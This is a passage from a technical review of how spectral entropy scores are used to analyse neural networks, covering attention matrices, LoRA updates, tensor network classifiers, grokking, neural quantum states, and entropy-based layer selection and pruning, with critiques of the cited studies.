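The mask can raise the score. Uniform attention scores 0 without a mask, but with one, each token averages only over itself and earlier tokens. For two tokens, the rows are (1, 0) and (½, ½), and the score is 0.38. Li and Yao show that for masked uniform attention, the sum of the squared entries is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. This sum grows like $\ln T$, while the largest singular value stays between 1 and 2, so the number of substantial patterns rises slowly with the length of the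 text.

The experiment without the mask is also hard to interpret because the model never learned how strongly a token should attend to later ones. The higher scores in some heads may come from arbitrary values in the part of the matrix that the mask hid during training.

### A formula for untrained attention

Chen and colleagues support their results with two theorems. The first concerns the score of an attention matrix $A$ for a text of $T$ tokens. As $T$ grows,

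$$S(A)=C\ln T+\text{const},\qquad C=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The assumptions, from *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024), are that the query and key weights are random, the token vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and there is no causal mask. The attention matrix is then a uniform matrix, with every entry equal to $1/T$, plus a remainder $A^\perp$. For large $T$, the singular values of $\sqrt T A^\perp$ follow a fixed quarter-circle distribution with mean square $\sigma^2$, so $\sigma$ measures the size of the remainder.

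The proof adds the contributions of the two parts. They are perpendicular when we treat each matrix as one long vector, so their squared sizes, 1 and $\sigma^2$, add. Uniform attention supplies one pattern with weight $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. The remaining weight, $C$, is divided among about $T$ patterns with weights of order $1/T$. The logarithm of each small weight is about $-\ln T$, so together these patterns contribute $C\ln T$.

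The constant in the published theorem counts one term twice. Adding the two contributions in the proof gives

$$S(A)\approx h(C)+C\left(\ln T-\tfrac12\right),\qquad h(C)=-C\ln C-(1-C)\ln(1-C).$$

The term $h(C)$ is the entropy of the split between the uniform part and the rest, and $\ln T-\tfrac12$ is the random baseline for a square matrix. So an untrained attention matrix scores like one dominant pattern plus a random matrix.

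We can also estimate $C$ from the logits, the raw values that the model exponentiates and then scales so that each row of attention weights adds up to one. If the heads are large and the logits have variance $s^2$, then $C\approx1-e^{-s^2}$. If the variance is 1, $C$ is about 0.63, and a text of 1,024 tokens gives a score of about 4.7. If the logits are nearly equal, $C$ is close to 0.

Chen and colleagues call the result the Attention Cardy Formula, after a formula for critical quantum systems, and describe it as an area law with a logarithmic correction. The comparison depends on what we count as the size of the system. Cardy's formula uses the logarithm of the number of particles, but in the profile of a matrix the particles are digits, and doubling the text adds only one digit to the row number. Each doubling raises the score by $C\ln2$, so the score grows by a fixed amount per digit,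 which is a volume law with a reduced slope. Another difference is that the order-2 Rényi entropy approaches the constant $2\ln(1+\sigma^2)$ for untrained attention but grows logarithmically in critical systems.

The theorem relates the score at the row-column cut to the length of the text. The experiments show how the score varies with the cut, the training step and $\alpha$, so they don't test the formula. Nait Saada and colleagues found that one singular value stands out even when real text violates the assumption of perpendicular token vectors, but they tested untrained models without a causal mask. Li and Yao object that independent random logits do not reflect the structure of a trained transformer. They propose a model that keeps the singular values of the logit matrix but places them along its diagonal. With a mask and a limited number of large singular values, the effective rank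 in this model grows like $\ln T$, so the score grows only like $\ln\ln T$. Their model is also inaccurate for trained attention, giving a median stable rank of 27.51 for GPT-2 when the measured value is 1.18.

### When does the output's score vanish?

The second theorem is about the attention layer's output $X$, which has a row for each token. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the squared singular values of $X$, and define

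$$\eta=\sum_{i\ge2}\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1}\right)^2,\qquad \delta=\sum_{i\ge2}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1}.$$

The stable rank of $XX^{\mathsf T}$ is $1+\eta$. By the theorem, if $\eta$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/T^3$, the score of $X$ vanishes at least as fast as $(\ln T)/T$. The main step is the inequality $\delta^2\le(T-1)\eta$, which makes $\delta$ shrink at least as fast as $1/T$, so nearly all the weight is on the first pattern.

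Nait Saada and colleagues state this rate for untrained attention layers, but it conflicts with the quarter-circle distribution. For an untrained attention matrix, the squared singular values after the first add up to $\sigma^2$ times the first. Random value weights leave this ratio nearly unchanged when there are many of them, so $\delta\approx\sigma^2$. The same inequality then requires $\eta$ to be at least about $\sigma^4/(T-1)$. The stable rank can still approach 1, but far more slowly than $1/T^3$, and the score of $X$ grows with $\ln T$ instead of vanishing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that the output of an untrained layer can behave this way, so they present the collapse as a conditional result that might apply to trained networks.

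The output scores in the experiments were low and stable. They were low partly because they were computed from $XX^{\mathsf T}$ instead of $X$. The singular values of $XX^{\mathsf T}$ are the squares of those of $X$, so squaring them again gives weights based on fourth powers. For example, a table with singular values 3, 1 and 1 scores 0.60, while the same table multiplied by its transpose scores 0.13.

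### Does attention hide the differences?

In fine-tuning, the weight updates have complicated and varied profiles, but the attention matrices and outputs have nearly the same low scores. Chen and colleagues compare this to the no-hair theorem in physics, according to which mass, charge and angular momentum completely describe a stationary black hole from the outside, whatever fell into it. They propose that attention smooths out the differences between the updates, which would explain why LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning.

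Some evidence suggests that attention uses few of the patterns its weights allow. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) counted how many patterns account for a given share of the variance in five language models. In three of them, reaching that share took 66 to 75 patterns for the matrix that combines query and key weights, but only 10 or 11 for the attention values for real texts. However, the study examined complete weight matrices and did not compare fine-tuning methods.

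The attention scores could be stable because the updates are small, without any smoothing. The model computes attention from $W_0+\Delta W$, but the profile describes only $\Delta W$ and ignores its magnitude. If $\Delta W$ is small, two updates with very different profiles will both leave attention almost unchanged. The attention scores were already near their final values after the first training step, when the model had barely changed. Chen and colleagues also found that the scores remained stable at $\alpha=512$ but rose sharply in several heads at $\alpha=4096$, as we would expect if larger updates eventually overwhelm the original weights. To separate the two explanations, one could add a random update of the same size and check whether the attention scores stay the same.

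Two attention matrices can also have the same score but different attention patterns, because reordering a matrix's rows changes which tokens each token attends to without changing the score.

The similar test losses are weaker evidence than they seem, because Chen and colleagues chose the learning rates for the main comparison so that both methods would reach about the same loss. Models with similar losses can also differ in other ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found differences in the models' behaviour and in the directions of their strongest weight patterns. LoRA introduced strong new patterns unlike any in the original weights, while full fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing ones. The new patterns were absent in a LoRA model with rank 2,048. The score does not reflect this difference because it depends on the patterns' strengths, not their directions.

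### Other studies of weight matrices

No independent group appears to have repeated the profiles for LoRA and full fine-tuning. The review *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) summarises the study but does not test it.

The earlier *Compressing deep neural networks by matrix product operators* (2019) scored the weights of image classifiers. It built a layer as a chain in which every link separates groups of paired input and output digits, like the alternating order in the 4 by 4 example. The scores were generally higher for a network trained on pictures of clothing than for one trained on handwritten numerals. For the clothing network, the score at the middle link was close to the maximum for a link of size 24, so a larger link might have shown a greater difference between the two networks. The paper interprets the scores as a rough measure of how non-local the correlations in the images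 are. They are not comparable with the LoRA profiles because the digits are ordered differently.

*Classical Neural Networks on Quantum Devices via Tensor Network Disentanglers* (2025) used the same kind of chain for weight matrices of trained networks. Representing a matrix exactly typically required links of nearly the maximum size, and simply reducing the link size made the network perform much worse. This agrees with the high outer scores of the LoRA profiles, though link size counts all nonzero patterns regardless of their strength.

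The training algorithm can also change the score of a weight matrix. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), the entropy of the singular values in the feed-forward layers of a small language model rose during training with Muon, an algorithm that makes the patterns in each update more equal in strength. A difference in score between two networks may therefore come from the algorithm rather than the task.

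Some studies of weights measure other properties besides entropy. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports the total size of each matrix as well as its effective rank, because either can change without the other. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also tracks whether the singular vectors of successive weight matrices align, and finds that they begin to do so early in training. Both kinds of measurement would help interpret the LoRA profiles.

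Both studies use Roy and Vetterli's effective rank. The first takes the weights from unsquared singular values, so its results can differ from the score, and one can even rise while the other falls. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) gives an example with singular values 10 and 2 and eight values of 0.1. Changing the 10 to 12 and the small values to 0.2 raises the unsquared effective rank from 2.19 to 2.49 but lowers the squared version from 1.19 to 1.15.

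## What does the score mean when the whole model is a tensor network?

In some classifiers, every input feature has its own index in one large tensor of trained weights. A bipartition of this tensor divides the input features into two groups, and the score measures how far the model's function is from a product of two functions, one for each group. Several studies use the score of a single feature as a measure of its importance. A feature with a score of exactly zero cannot affect the predicted class, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the feature matters.

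### A weight for every combination of features

Take a model with two features, $a$ and $b$. A two-level encoding turns them into the pairs $(\cos a,\sin a)$ and $(\cos b,\sin b)$. The model has a weight for each way of picking one number from each pair, and its output is

$$f(a,b)=W_{00}\cos a\cos b+W_{01}\cos a\sin b+W_{10}\sin a\cos b+W_{11}\sin a\sin b.$$

If all four weights in $W$ are 1, the output is $(\cos a+\sin a)(\cos b+\sin b)$. The matrix is separable and scores 0. If $W$ is the identity matrix, the output is $\cos(a-b)$, which depends on how close the two features are, and the score is $\ln2$.

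A model with $N$ features has $2^N$ weights for each class, or about a billion for 30 features. A tensor network stores them indirectly, as small tables linked in a chain (a matrix product state) or a tree. Each index belongs to a feature, whereas in the chains that Chen and colleagues built from language-model weights, each index belongs to a digit of a row or column number.

To score a single feature, we use its two levels as the rows and combine all other features and the class label into the columns. The table has two rows, so there are at most two spectral weights, $p$ and $1-p$:

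$$S_j=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)\le\ln2\approx0.693.$$

The score also depends on the encoding. Suppose we encode the features as $(1,a)$ and $(1,b)$ instead, and the output is $1+ab$. The weight matrix is the identity, and its score is $\ln2$. If we measure $a$ in units a tenth as large, its value grows tenfold, so the second weight must shrink to 0.1 for the model to compute the same function. The score then falls to 0.06.

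### How much dependence can a network model?

Levine and colleagues developed their theory for convolutional arithmetic circuits, which are image networks that use multiplication where ordinary ones use functions such as ReLU. A circuit divides the image into patches and applies several functions to each patch. It then alternates between recombining the channels and multiplying results from neighbouring patches, until a single vector remains for the readout. The circuit is equivalent to a weight tensor with one index per patch, stored as a tree. The size of each link in the tree is the number of channels in the corresponding layer.

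This structure limits the score. To separate two groups of patches, we cut links until no path connects them. If we fix the indices on the cut links, the network becomes a function of one group times a function of the other. When the cut links have sizes 4 and 16, the full model is a sum of at most 64 such products, so the score is at most $\ln 64$. Each way of separating the groups gives an upper limit, and the score can't exceed the lowest.

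As an example, take 16 patches in a row, four functions per patch and four layers, each of which multiplies neighbouring results in pairs. The formulas of Levine and colleagues give these upper limits:

| Channels, from first to last layer | Left half against right half | Odd patches against even patches |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | $\ln4\approx1.39$ | $\ln256\approx5.55$ |
| 4, 4, 16, 16 | $\ln16\approx2.77$ | $\ln256\approx5.55$ |
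| 16, 16, 4, 4 | $\ln4\approx1.39$ | $\ln65{,}536\approx11.09$ |

Extra channels help the circuit relate distant regions when added to the late layers, and neighbours when added to the early ones. Depth also matters, because in a circuit with a single hidden layer the limit for any split is at most the logarithm of that layer's number of channels. A single-layer circuit would need 256 channels to match the 5.55 in the first row. With 64 patches it would need about 4.3 billion, while the deep circuit would still need only 4 per layer.

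Levine and colleagues also prove that if all channel numbers are powers of the same integer, almost every choice of weights reaches the limit on the rank. But the score can be low even when the rank is high, so a trained circuit's score can still be far below its upper limit.

They tested the design rule on ordinary convolutional networks with ReLU and max pooling, which the theorems do not cover. The task was to recognise handwritten digits at random positions on a black background of 64 by 64 pixels. The digits were 8 pixels wide in one version and 32 in the other. The two networks compared had the same number of weights, but one had most of its channels in the early layers and the other had most in the late layers. The network with more early channels was clearly better on small digits and the other was clearly better on large ones, as the theory suggests, though the gap narrowed as both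 networks grew. The experiment did not measure entropy, so it supports the rule about channels but does not show that the trained networks relied on high scores.

Anagiannis and Cheng (2021), in *Entangled q-Convolutional Neural Nets*, measured the score for such a model. They made the circuit easier to train by adding batch normalisation, which keeps the repeated products from becoming too large or too small. On images of 16 by 16 pixels, the best accuracy was 97% for handwritten digits and 89% for clothing. The score between the left and right halves started near zero, fluctuated for about ten passes through the data, and then rose steadily to final values of the order of $\ln2$. In their typical run, the last layer had 162 channels, which allow a maximum score of about 5.1, far above the measured values.

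Higher scores went with lower training error, both within a run and across many runs. Anagiannis and Cheng conclude that the network has to learn the entanglement structure of the data. But the association was weaker for test error, and they acknowledge that part of the rise in the score is tied to overfitting.

*What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (2023) applies the entropy to the data instead. Its theorems cover tensor networks equivalent to locally connected neural networks, a family that includes convolutional networks. Such a network can predict accurately if and only if the data have low entanglement under certain "canonical" partitions, which separate blocks of neighbouring features from the rest. This is consistent with the advice to build networks that permit high entropy, because both results require the network's maximum entropy to be at least as high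 as the data require. A network of limited size can meet this condition only if the data require little entropy. The order of the features matters because it determines which ones are neighbours, and the paper derives a practical method for making data more suitable.

### Does a high score mean that a feature is important?

Some studies of trained models score each feature separately. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, the 2026 paper on radar images, argues that the score measures how much information a feature shares with the rest of the model, and therefore how relevant that feature is to the classification. The score is calculated from the weights alone, so it has no sampling error.

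The argument holds for a score of zero. In that case the weight tensor is separable, and the outputs for all classes share a factor that depends only on this feature. Multiplying every output by the same nonzero number doesn't change which is largest, so the feature can't affect the predicted class.

The argument fails for high scores. Consider a classifier with three features and the two outputs

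$$f^0=\cos(a-b)\cos c,\qquad f^1=\cos(a-b)\sin c.$$

All three features have the maximum score of $\ln2$. But $a$ and $b$ contribute the same factor to both outputs, so the predicted class depends on $c$ alone. The scores of $a$ and $b$ are high because the model entangles them with each other.

Real data can widen the gap further. A pixel that is black in every image cannot help distinguish the images, whatever its score. The weight tensor also covers all possible inputs, most of which look like random noise. Anagiannis and Cheng likewise say that the probabilities their own model assigns to images are trustworthy only for inputs similar to the training data.

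#### Radar images

The radar study provides the best evidence for single-feature scores, because it includes cases where the important pixels are known. The data were images of eight types of military vehicle, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. A tree-shaped network classified 99.05% of the test images correctly, and the scores were much higher where the vehicles were than in the background.

The researchers then changed one background pixel in every image so that its brightness indicated the vehicle type. A network trained on these images reached 99.3% accuracy on test images with the same change but 92.68% on the originals. The altered pixel had by far the highest score. In another test, they added a different faint noise pattern to the background for each vehicle type. Accuracy was 99.86% with the patterns and 82.18% without them, and the scores in the background were now high.

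The score therefore revealed both shortcuts without any clean data for comparison. It was less informative about how much the network depended on them. One pixel scored far higher than all the others, yet the network still correctly classified more than nine in ten of the original images, where that pixel was no longer reliable.

The study also compressed the network by discarding small singular values at its links. The network lost no accuracy at about 75% of its original size, and at about 47% its accuracy was still 97.11%. This shows that the network can do without the weak patterns at its links, but not whether it needs the high-scoring pixels.

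#### Brain scans

Pomarico, Magnifico and colleagues (2026), in *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks*, trained matrix product states to distinguish healthy people from patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The data came from 383 adults in three groups of nearly equal size. Each model used 30 measurements of grey matter, and the researchers repeated the training with 15 random splits into training and test data. The median accuracy was 67% for schizophrenia and 65% for bipolar disorder. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 71% and 59%. The matrix product state's figures come from its best point during training, so they may overstate its accuracy.

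A separate selection method chose 12 brain regions for schizophrenia and 5 for bipolar disorder in all 15 runs, and Pomarico and colleagues reported single-feature scores for these regions. The scores were high, similar across regions, and stable from run to run. Shapley values, which estimate each feature's contribution to a model's predictions, varied more. The researchers conclude that the entropy reliably measures how well the model integrates a feature, which they distinguish from the feature's contribution to the classification.

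Stability across data splits shows that the score depends little on which people are in the training set. But the score could be stable only because it is close to its maximum. For a random weight tensor with 30 two-level features and two classes, Page's formula puts each single-feature score within about a billionth of the maximum, $\ln2$. These scores would barely change between splits, even though the model had learned nothing. Comparing the trained scores with those of the same network before training would show whether this explains the stability.

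The comparison with Shapley values also involves two different models, because those values came from XGBoost. Some of their variation may reflect how much the decision trees change from one split to the next. Computing Shapley values for the matrix product state itself would allow a fairer comparison.

#### Network-security logs

Score and importance clearly diverge in one case from an earlier study. In *Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Aizpurua, Palmer and Orús (2024) trained a matrix product state on normal events from computer logs. The squared output gives the probability of an event, and the system flags improbable events as possible attacks. The data contained 674,704 events, 1,007 of them related to attacks. The system flagged an average of 83.5% of the attack events and wrongly flagged 1.39% of the normal ones.

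Each event had 23 features. Some had more than two possible values, so their scores could exceed $\ln2$. Features 8, 12, 14 and 20 had high scores, while features 2, 9 and 15 scored below 0.2. But Aizpurua and colleagues judged importance from probabilities rather than these scores, and they found feature 2 among the most useful. The model gave its values a mean probability of 0.87 in normal events and 0.03 in attacks.

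A feature's score cannot exceed the Shannon entropy of its own probability distribution, so a feature that nearly always has the same value must have a low score. Such a feature can still be very useful in anomaly detection because any departure from its usual value is suspicious.

#### The missing removal test

None of these studies removed the highest-scoring features and checked whether accuracy fell more than after removing the same number of low-scoring or random ones. The experiment with altered radar pixels comes closest. It shows that the score can find an artificial clue strongly linked to the class, but not that the ranking is right when many features each contribute a little, as is probably the case for the brain scans.

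### Entropy during grokking

Other studies follow the scores at the cuts of a matrix product state during training. In *Grokking as an entanglement transition in tensor network machine learning* (2025), Pomarico, Monaco and colleagues looked for a link between these scores and grokking. They trained models to distinguish sneakers from other clothing in images of 6 by 6 pixels. They used only 60 images per class, half of them for testing.

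In the example of dresses and sneakers, accuracy on test images rose suddenly after about 60 passes along the chain and reached 88% after 100. The scores initially followed a volume law, as expected for random weights, then fell sharply at about the time accuracy rose. Just before this change, a few spectral weights at the middle cut separated from the rest, some rising to about 0.5.

The group then trained models to recognise liver cancer from gene activity, using 20 sets of 23 to 48 genes, and tested them on data from a separate study. The entropy transition occurred in all 20 cases, but test performance was clearly better than guessing in only about 60% of them. Pomarico and colleagues conclude that grokking implies an entropy transition, but not vice versa.

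They fitted a power law to measure how quickly the score grows with distance from the end of the chain. An exponent of 1 means a volume law. In their published figures, the exponent at the left end fell from about 0.97 to between 0.56 and 0.77. The final values averaged 0.63 for the 12 gene sets that they considered accurate enough for further analysis and 0.66 for the other 8, and the two groups' values overlapped almost completely. The final exponent would therefore be a poor guide to which models generalise.

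The score doesn't always change in the same direction either. In the two gene sets of greatest biological interest, the score at the middle of the chain eventually rose above its random starting value. One of these sets had the highest test accuracy of all, 78%. The profile of scores along the chain also depends on how the genes are ordered, and genes have no natural order. Single-feature scores don't depend on this ordering.

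The training method may partly explain why the entropy falls even without generalisation. At the link being trained, each training example adds one separable term to the weights, so an update from 60 images has at most 60 such terms, whether the model is memorising the images or finding a general rule. As these terms replace the random starting weights, the entropy can fall in both cases. Anagiannis and Cheng saw a rise instead, but their network started near zero.

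A follow-up confirms that a sharp fall in entropy can accompany overfitting. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) trained one model on three kinds of clothing and another on satellite measurements of vineyards, olive groves and other cropland. The entropy dropped sharply in both. The clothing model recognised sneakers in about 90% of test images but failed on bags. The satellite model's test accuracies for the three classes were about 50%, 35% and 28%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

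To tell the cases apart, the follow-up study used O-information, which is positive when several quantities mostly repeat the same information and negative when the information is mostly in their combination. O-information for the three class outputs became positive in the clothing model and stayed negative in the satellite model. With only one example of each kind, it is too early to treat the sign as a test for grokking.

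### When the network represents a quantum state

A neural quantum state takes a configuration of particles, such as a list of up or down spins, and outputs the amplitude of that configuration. For any division of the particles into two groups, the score is therefore the physical entanglement entropy between the groups in the state that the network represents. A network that cannot reach the entropy of the system under study cannot represent that system accurately.

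Paul (2025), in *Bound on entanglement in neural quantum states*, proves an upper limit for networks with $n$ spins and $k$ nonlinear operations, each acting on a single number:

$$S\le c\,k\ln n,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The proof has four steps:

1. With $k$ nonlinear operations, the output depends on at most $k+1$ weighted sums of the spins.
2. If the nonlinear functions are smooth enough, a polynomial in these sums approximates the output, with an error that shrinks exponentially as its degree $d$ grows.
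3. Each sum has a part from one group of spins and a part from the other. Multiplying out the powers of these sums gives at most $\left[(d+1)(d+2)/2\right]^{k+1}$ separable terms.
4. A degree proportional to $n$ makes the error negligible. The logarithm of the number of terms then grows no faster than $k\ln n$.

A network with one nonlinear operation can produce a score that grows logarithmically with the number of spins, $n$. One example is the state that gives equal amplitudes to all configurations with as many spins up as down, and zero to the rest. A network can compute these amplitudes by adding up the spins and applying one function to the total. For four spins divided into two pairs, the spectral weights are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and the score is 0.87. For many spins divided in half, the score grows like $\tfrac12\ln n$. In a matrix product state, the score at a cut cannot exceed the logarithm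 of the link size, so the links must grow with $n$ to reach the same score.

A volume law requires many more nonlinear operations, at least on the order of $n/\ln n$. Paul also computed the entropy of random networks with up to 22 spins. In networks built from cosine functions, the entropy stayed below a volume law until the number of cosines was comparable to the number of spins. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, but his numerical experiments suggest that the same scaling holds there too.

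## Does acting on the score improve a network?

Researchers have used the score to choose layers, remove parts of a network and shape its training. Some of these uses have helped, but mostly by small amounts, and few studies compare the score with a simple rule such as choosing a layer at a fixed depth. The largest improvement came from a training loss that doesn't include the score.

A score can be useful for selection without explaining what a network computes, for example if it peaks at the depth where the good layers are. To support an explanation, experiments must also show that performance changes with the score when everything else stays the same.

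### Choosing layers for a draft model

In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and a large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects, so generation is faster when it accepts more of them. In the EAGLE3 method, the draft model also receives hidden states from three of the large model's layers, one near the start, one in the middle and one near the end.

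Goel and colleagues replaced these default layers with a set chosen by entropy:

1. They ran the large model on 200 sample conversations and kept the 30% of tokens at which its next-token prediction was most uncertain. This made the scores vary less from prompt to prompt.
2. They scored each layer's averaged table of 32 rows and kept the highest-scoring layers as starting points.
3. They joined each starting layer with every other layer, scored the joined tables, kept the best sets and repeated the step until they had three layers.
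4. They trained a draft model on the hidden states of the winning set.

Placing tables side by side adds their Gram matrices, $K=\sum_l K_l$. A joined table can therefore score higher than any of its parts. For example, the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 0, but together they form the identity matrix and score $\ln2$. This explains how the last layer of Qwen3-4B, which scores only 0.044 on its own, could be in the best pair and the best triple. The sum also gives more weight to layers with longer vectors, whether or not those layers are more useful.

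The table shows the number of accepted tokens per pass, averaged over the study's four settings (two sizes of draft and two sampling temperatures).

| Choice of layers | Qwen3-4B | Entropy | Accepted tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Entropy | Accepted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 35 | 0.044 | 4.07 | 31 | 0.530 | 4.16 |
| EAGLE3 default | 2, 18, 33 | 0.441 | 4.25 | 2, 16, 29 | 0.687 | 4.38 |
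| High entropy, one layer | 28 | 0.469 | 4.28 | 26 | 0.718 | 4.33 |
| High entropy, two layers | 23, 35 | 0.625 | 4.33 | 22, 31 | 0.824 | 4.32 |
| High entropy, three layers | 5, 23, 35 | 0.627 | 4.34 | 1, 22, 31 | 0.910 | 4.34 |
| Lowest entropy, three layers | 0, 1, 35 | not given | 4.10 | not tested | | |

For Qwen, the three high-entropy layers beat the default by 1.6 to 2.2%, depending on the setting. The number of accepted tokens rose with entropy across the first five rows, and adding a third layer to the best pair barely changed either column. The lowest-entropy set was the worst of the three-layer sets, but slightly better than the last layer alone.

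Llama doesn't follow this pattern. Its default set has lower entropy than all the sets chosen by entropy, yet it gave the most accepted tokens, about 1% more than the high-entropy triple. Goel and colleagues attribute this to Llama's layers being more alike, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why a set with much higher entropy did slightly worse.

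The method also relied on layer position. Llama's first layer also has high entropy, so Goel and colleagues required any single chosen layer to come from the second half of the model. They did not apply this rule to larger sets, and Llama's triple includes layer 1. The low-entropy set is a weak control because it includes the model's first two layers. The model has done little processing of the context by then, so the position of these layers alone could explain the poor result.

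A fixed rule might have worked as well, since the three layers chosen in both models were an early one, one about two thirds of the way through and the last one. The study did not train draft models on layers chosen by such a rule or at random. Effective rank would have given the same choices as entropy, because it is the exponential of the entropy. Goel and colleagues did test a version that also favored layers with dissimilar features, and with three layers it did slightly worse than entropy alone in both models.

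### Choosing the layer with the lowest score

Skean and colleagues recommend the opposite choice. In slides presenting *Layer by Layer*, they advise users who need text embeddings but have no labelled data to take the layer with the lowest entropy, and say the improvement is 5 to 10%. They also suggest trying layers between 20% and 70% of the depth, and a fixed layer in that range would be the natural comparison for the lowest-entropy layer.

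In *The Router Within*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed similar advice for an AI agent that has to pick the right instruction document, or skill, from a large library. Their method uses two linear maps, which they train, to compare the hidden states of the task's tokens with those of each document. They read the hidden states from the layer with the lowest entropy after removing the token with the longest vector. In Qwen3-32B this was layer 44 of 64. The entropy fell from 4.01 to 1.83 in a single block, so removing one long vector did not eliminate the dip in this model.

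To check the choice, they then trained the maps at six depths, and layer 44 was the best at placing a correct document among the top 20. But when they compared the raw hidden states by the angle between them, without any training, layer 44 was the second-worst of 34 layers. It found 50% of the correct documents, compared with 92% for layer 60.

Layer 44 had the same hidden states and the same entropy in both tests, but the method read them differently. A low score therefore does not by itself make a layer good or bad. Even the trained comparison gives limited support to entropy, because the nearest alternatives were layers 32 and 55, and a rule such as "about 70% of the way through" would have picked the same layer. For a second model, Gemma, *The Router Within* used performance on validation data to choose the depth, and selected block 34 of 60.

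*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats high rank as desirable because higher-rank features are more likely to let a linear classifier separate two classes. It measures rank with RankMe, on a table with one row per question and answer. Guiding a draft model, embedding a text and detecting false answers may well need different layers because they are different tasks. Someone with a new task therefore can't tell from the score alone whether to look for a high or a low value.

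### Removing parts of a network

Papers on pruning (removing parts of a network to make it faster) sometimes use "entropy" to mean something other than the score. In *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) remove the blocks that add least to the entropy of the hidden states. They estimate this entropy from the distribution of activation values, either by sorting the values into bins or from the distances between nearest neighbours.

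An estimate from bins ignores how the values are arranged in the table. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

both contain two ones and two zeros, so their binned entropy is the same. Their scores are $\ln2$ and 0. The pruning results are therefore not evidence about entanglement entropy. Yang and colleagues also tried a Rényi entropy, which they do not describe as spectral, and it led to clearly worse choices.

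Their results do show how to test such a criterion. The usual approach is to remove blocks whose output points in nearly the same direction as their input, measured by cosine similarity. The table compares the two methods by the models' average accuracy on 11 benchmarks after removing attention layers. The full models each have 32 attention layers and score 62.8% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 60.1% (Mistral-7B).

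| Attention layers removed | Llama, entropy | Llama, cosine | Mistral, entropy | Mistral, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.7% | 62.8% | 59.9% | 59.8% |
| 8 | 62.7% | 62.7% | 59.5% | 59.4% |
| 12 | 60.1% | 60.1% | 57.6% | 54.8% |
| 16 | 47.8% | 43.5% | 49.5% | 44.5% |

Entropy had a clear advantage only when the models were already losing accuracy. For Llama with 12 layers removed, the two methods had identical results on every benchmark, so they almost certainly removed the same layers. Entropy rose least in the deeper layers, and the entropy method never removes the earliest layers, where entropy falls. Removing late attention layers by position would therefore be an important comparison, but the baselines did not include it.

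*EntropyPrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does use a spectral entropy, to speed up models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, represents an image with 576 tokens, many of which it doesn't need. The method arranges each token's vector as a table of 32 attention heads by 128 channels, subtracts the average row, scales every row to length one and computes the entropy. It then keeps the tokens with the highest entropy.

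Removing 77.8% of the image tokens in this way reduced computation by 68.2% and preserved 96.0% of the model's original performance. *EntropyPrune* reports better results than several other pruning methods, but the differences are small. With 192 tokens left, three of the other methods preserved between 96.9% and 97.1% of the original performance.

A single token's score can't show whether that token is redundant. Two patches of sky with identical vectors have identical scores, so the method keeps both or discards both. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean rich content, because a table of this size filled with random numbers would score about 3.3, close to the maximum of $\ln31\approx3.43$. The method may still work because informative patches tend to have more varied features across heads. A direct test would be to prune the same number of tokens using a simpler ranking, such as vector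 length, and compare the results.

The method also computes the entropy of the table of all image tokens at each layer and starts pruning where it drops sharply, which in LLaVA-1.5-7B is after the second layer. Every row has length one, so a single long vector can't cause this drop. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as a loss of information, but the entropy would also fall if the tokens became more alike.

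A third use is to decide how strongly to compress each weight matrix. *Layer-wise dynamic rank for compressing large language models* (2025) computes the exponential of the score for groups of rescaled weight matrices and treats a low value as a sign of redundancy. A more direct criterion is to keep the largest singular values across all the matrices, which minimizes the total squared error for a fixed total number of patterns. Entropy could do better only if that error predicts the model's performance poorly.

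### Losses that match entropies

Training can also act on the score directly, through an additional term in the loss that the network minimises. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Dynamics of Information Interplay in Supervised Learning*, did this for image classifiers. They compare two tables with one row per image. The first contains the image's features, and the second contains the readout's weights for the image's correct class. From each table they form a Gram matrix of cosines, $K_1$ and $K_2$, and compute its matrix-based entropy $H$. Two quantities compare the results:

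$$\mathrm{HDR}=\frac{|H(K_1)-H(K_2)|}{\max\{H(K_1),H(K_2)\}},\qquad \mathrm{MIR}=\frac{H(K_1)+H(K_2)-H(K_1\odot K_2)}{\min\{H(K_1),H(K_2)\}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. The idea comes from neural collapse, a state that classifiers often approach late in training. In this state, all images of a class have nearly the same features, which point in the same direction as the readout's weights for that class. In the ideal case, HDR is 0, and MIR is about 0.95 for ten classes.

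During ordinary training, MIR rose and HDR fell as test accuracy improved. Song and colleagues then added both quantities to the loss and reported higher accuracy, especially when only a few training images had labels.

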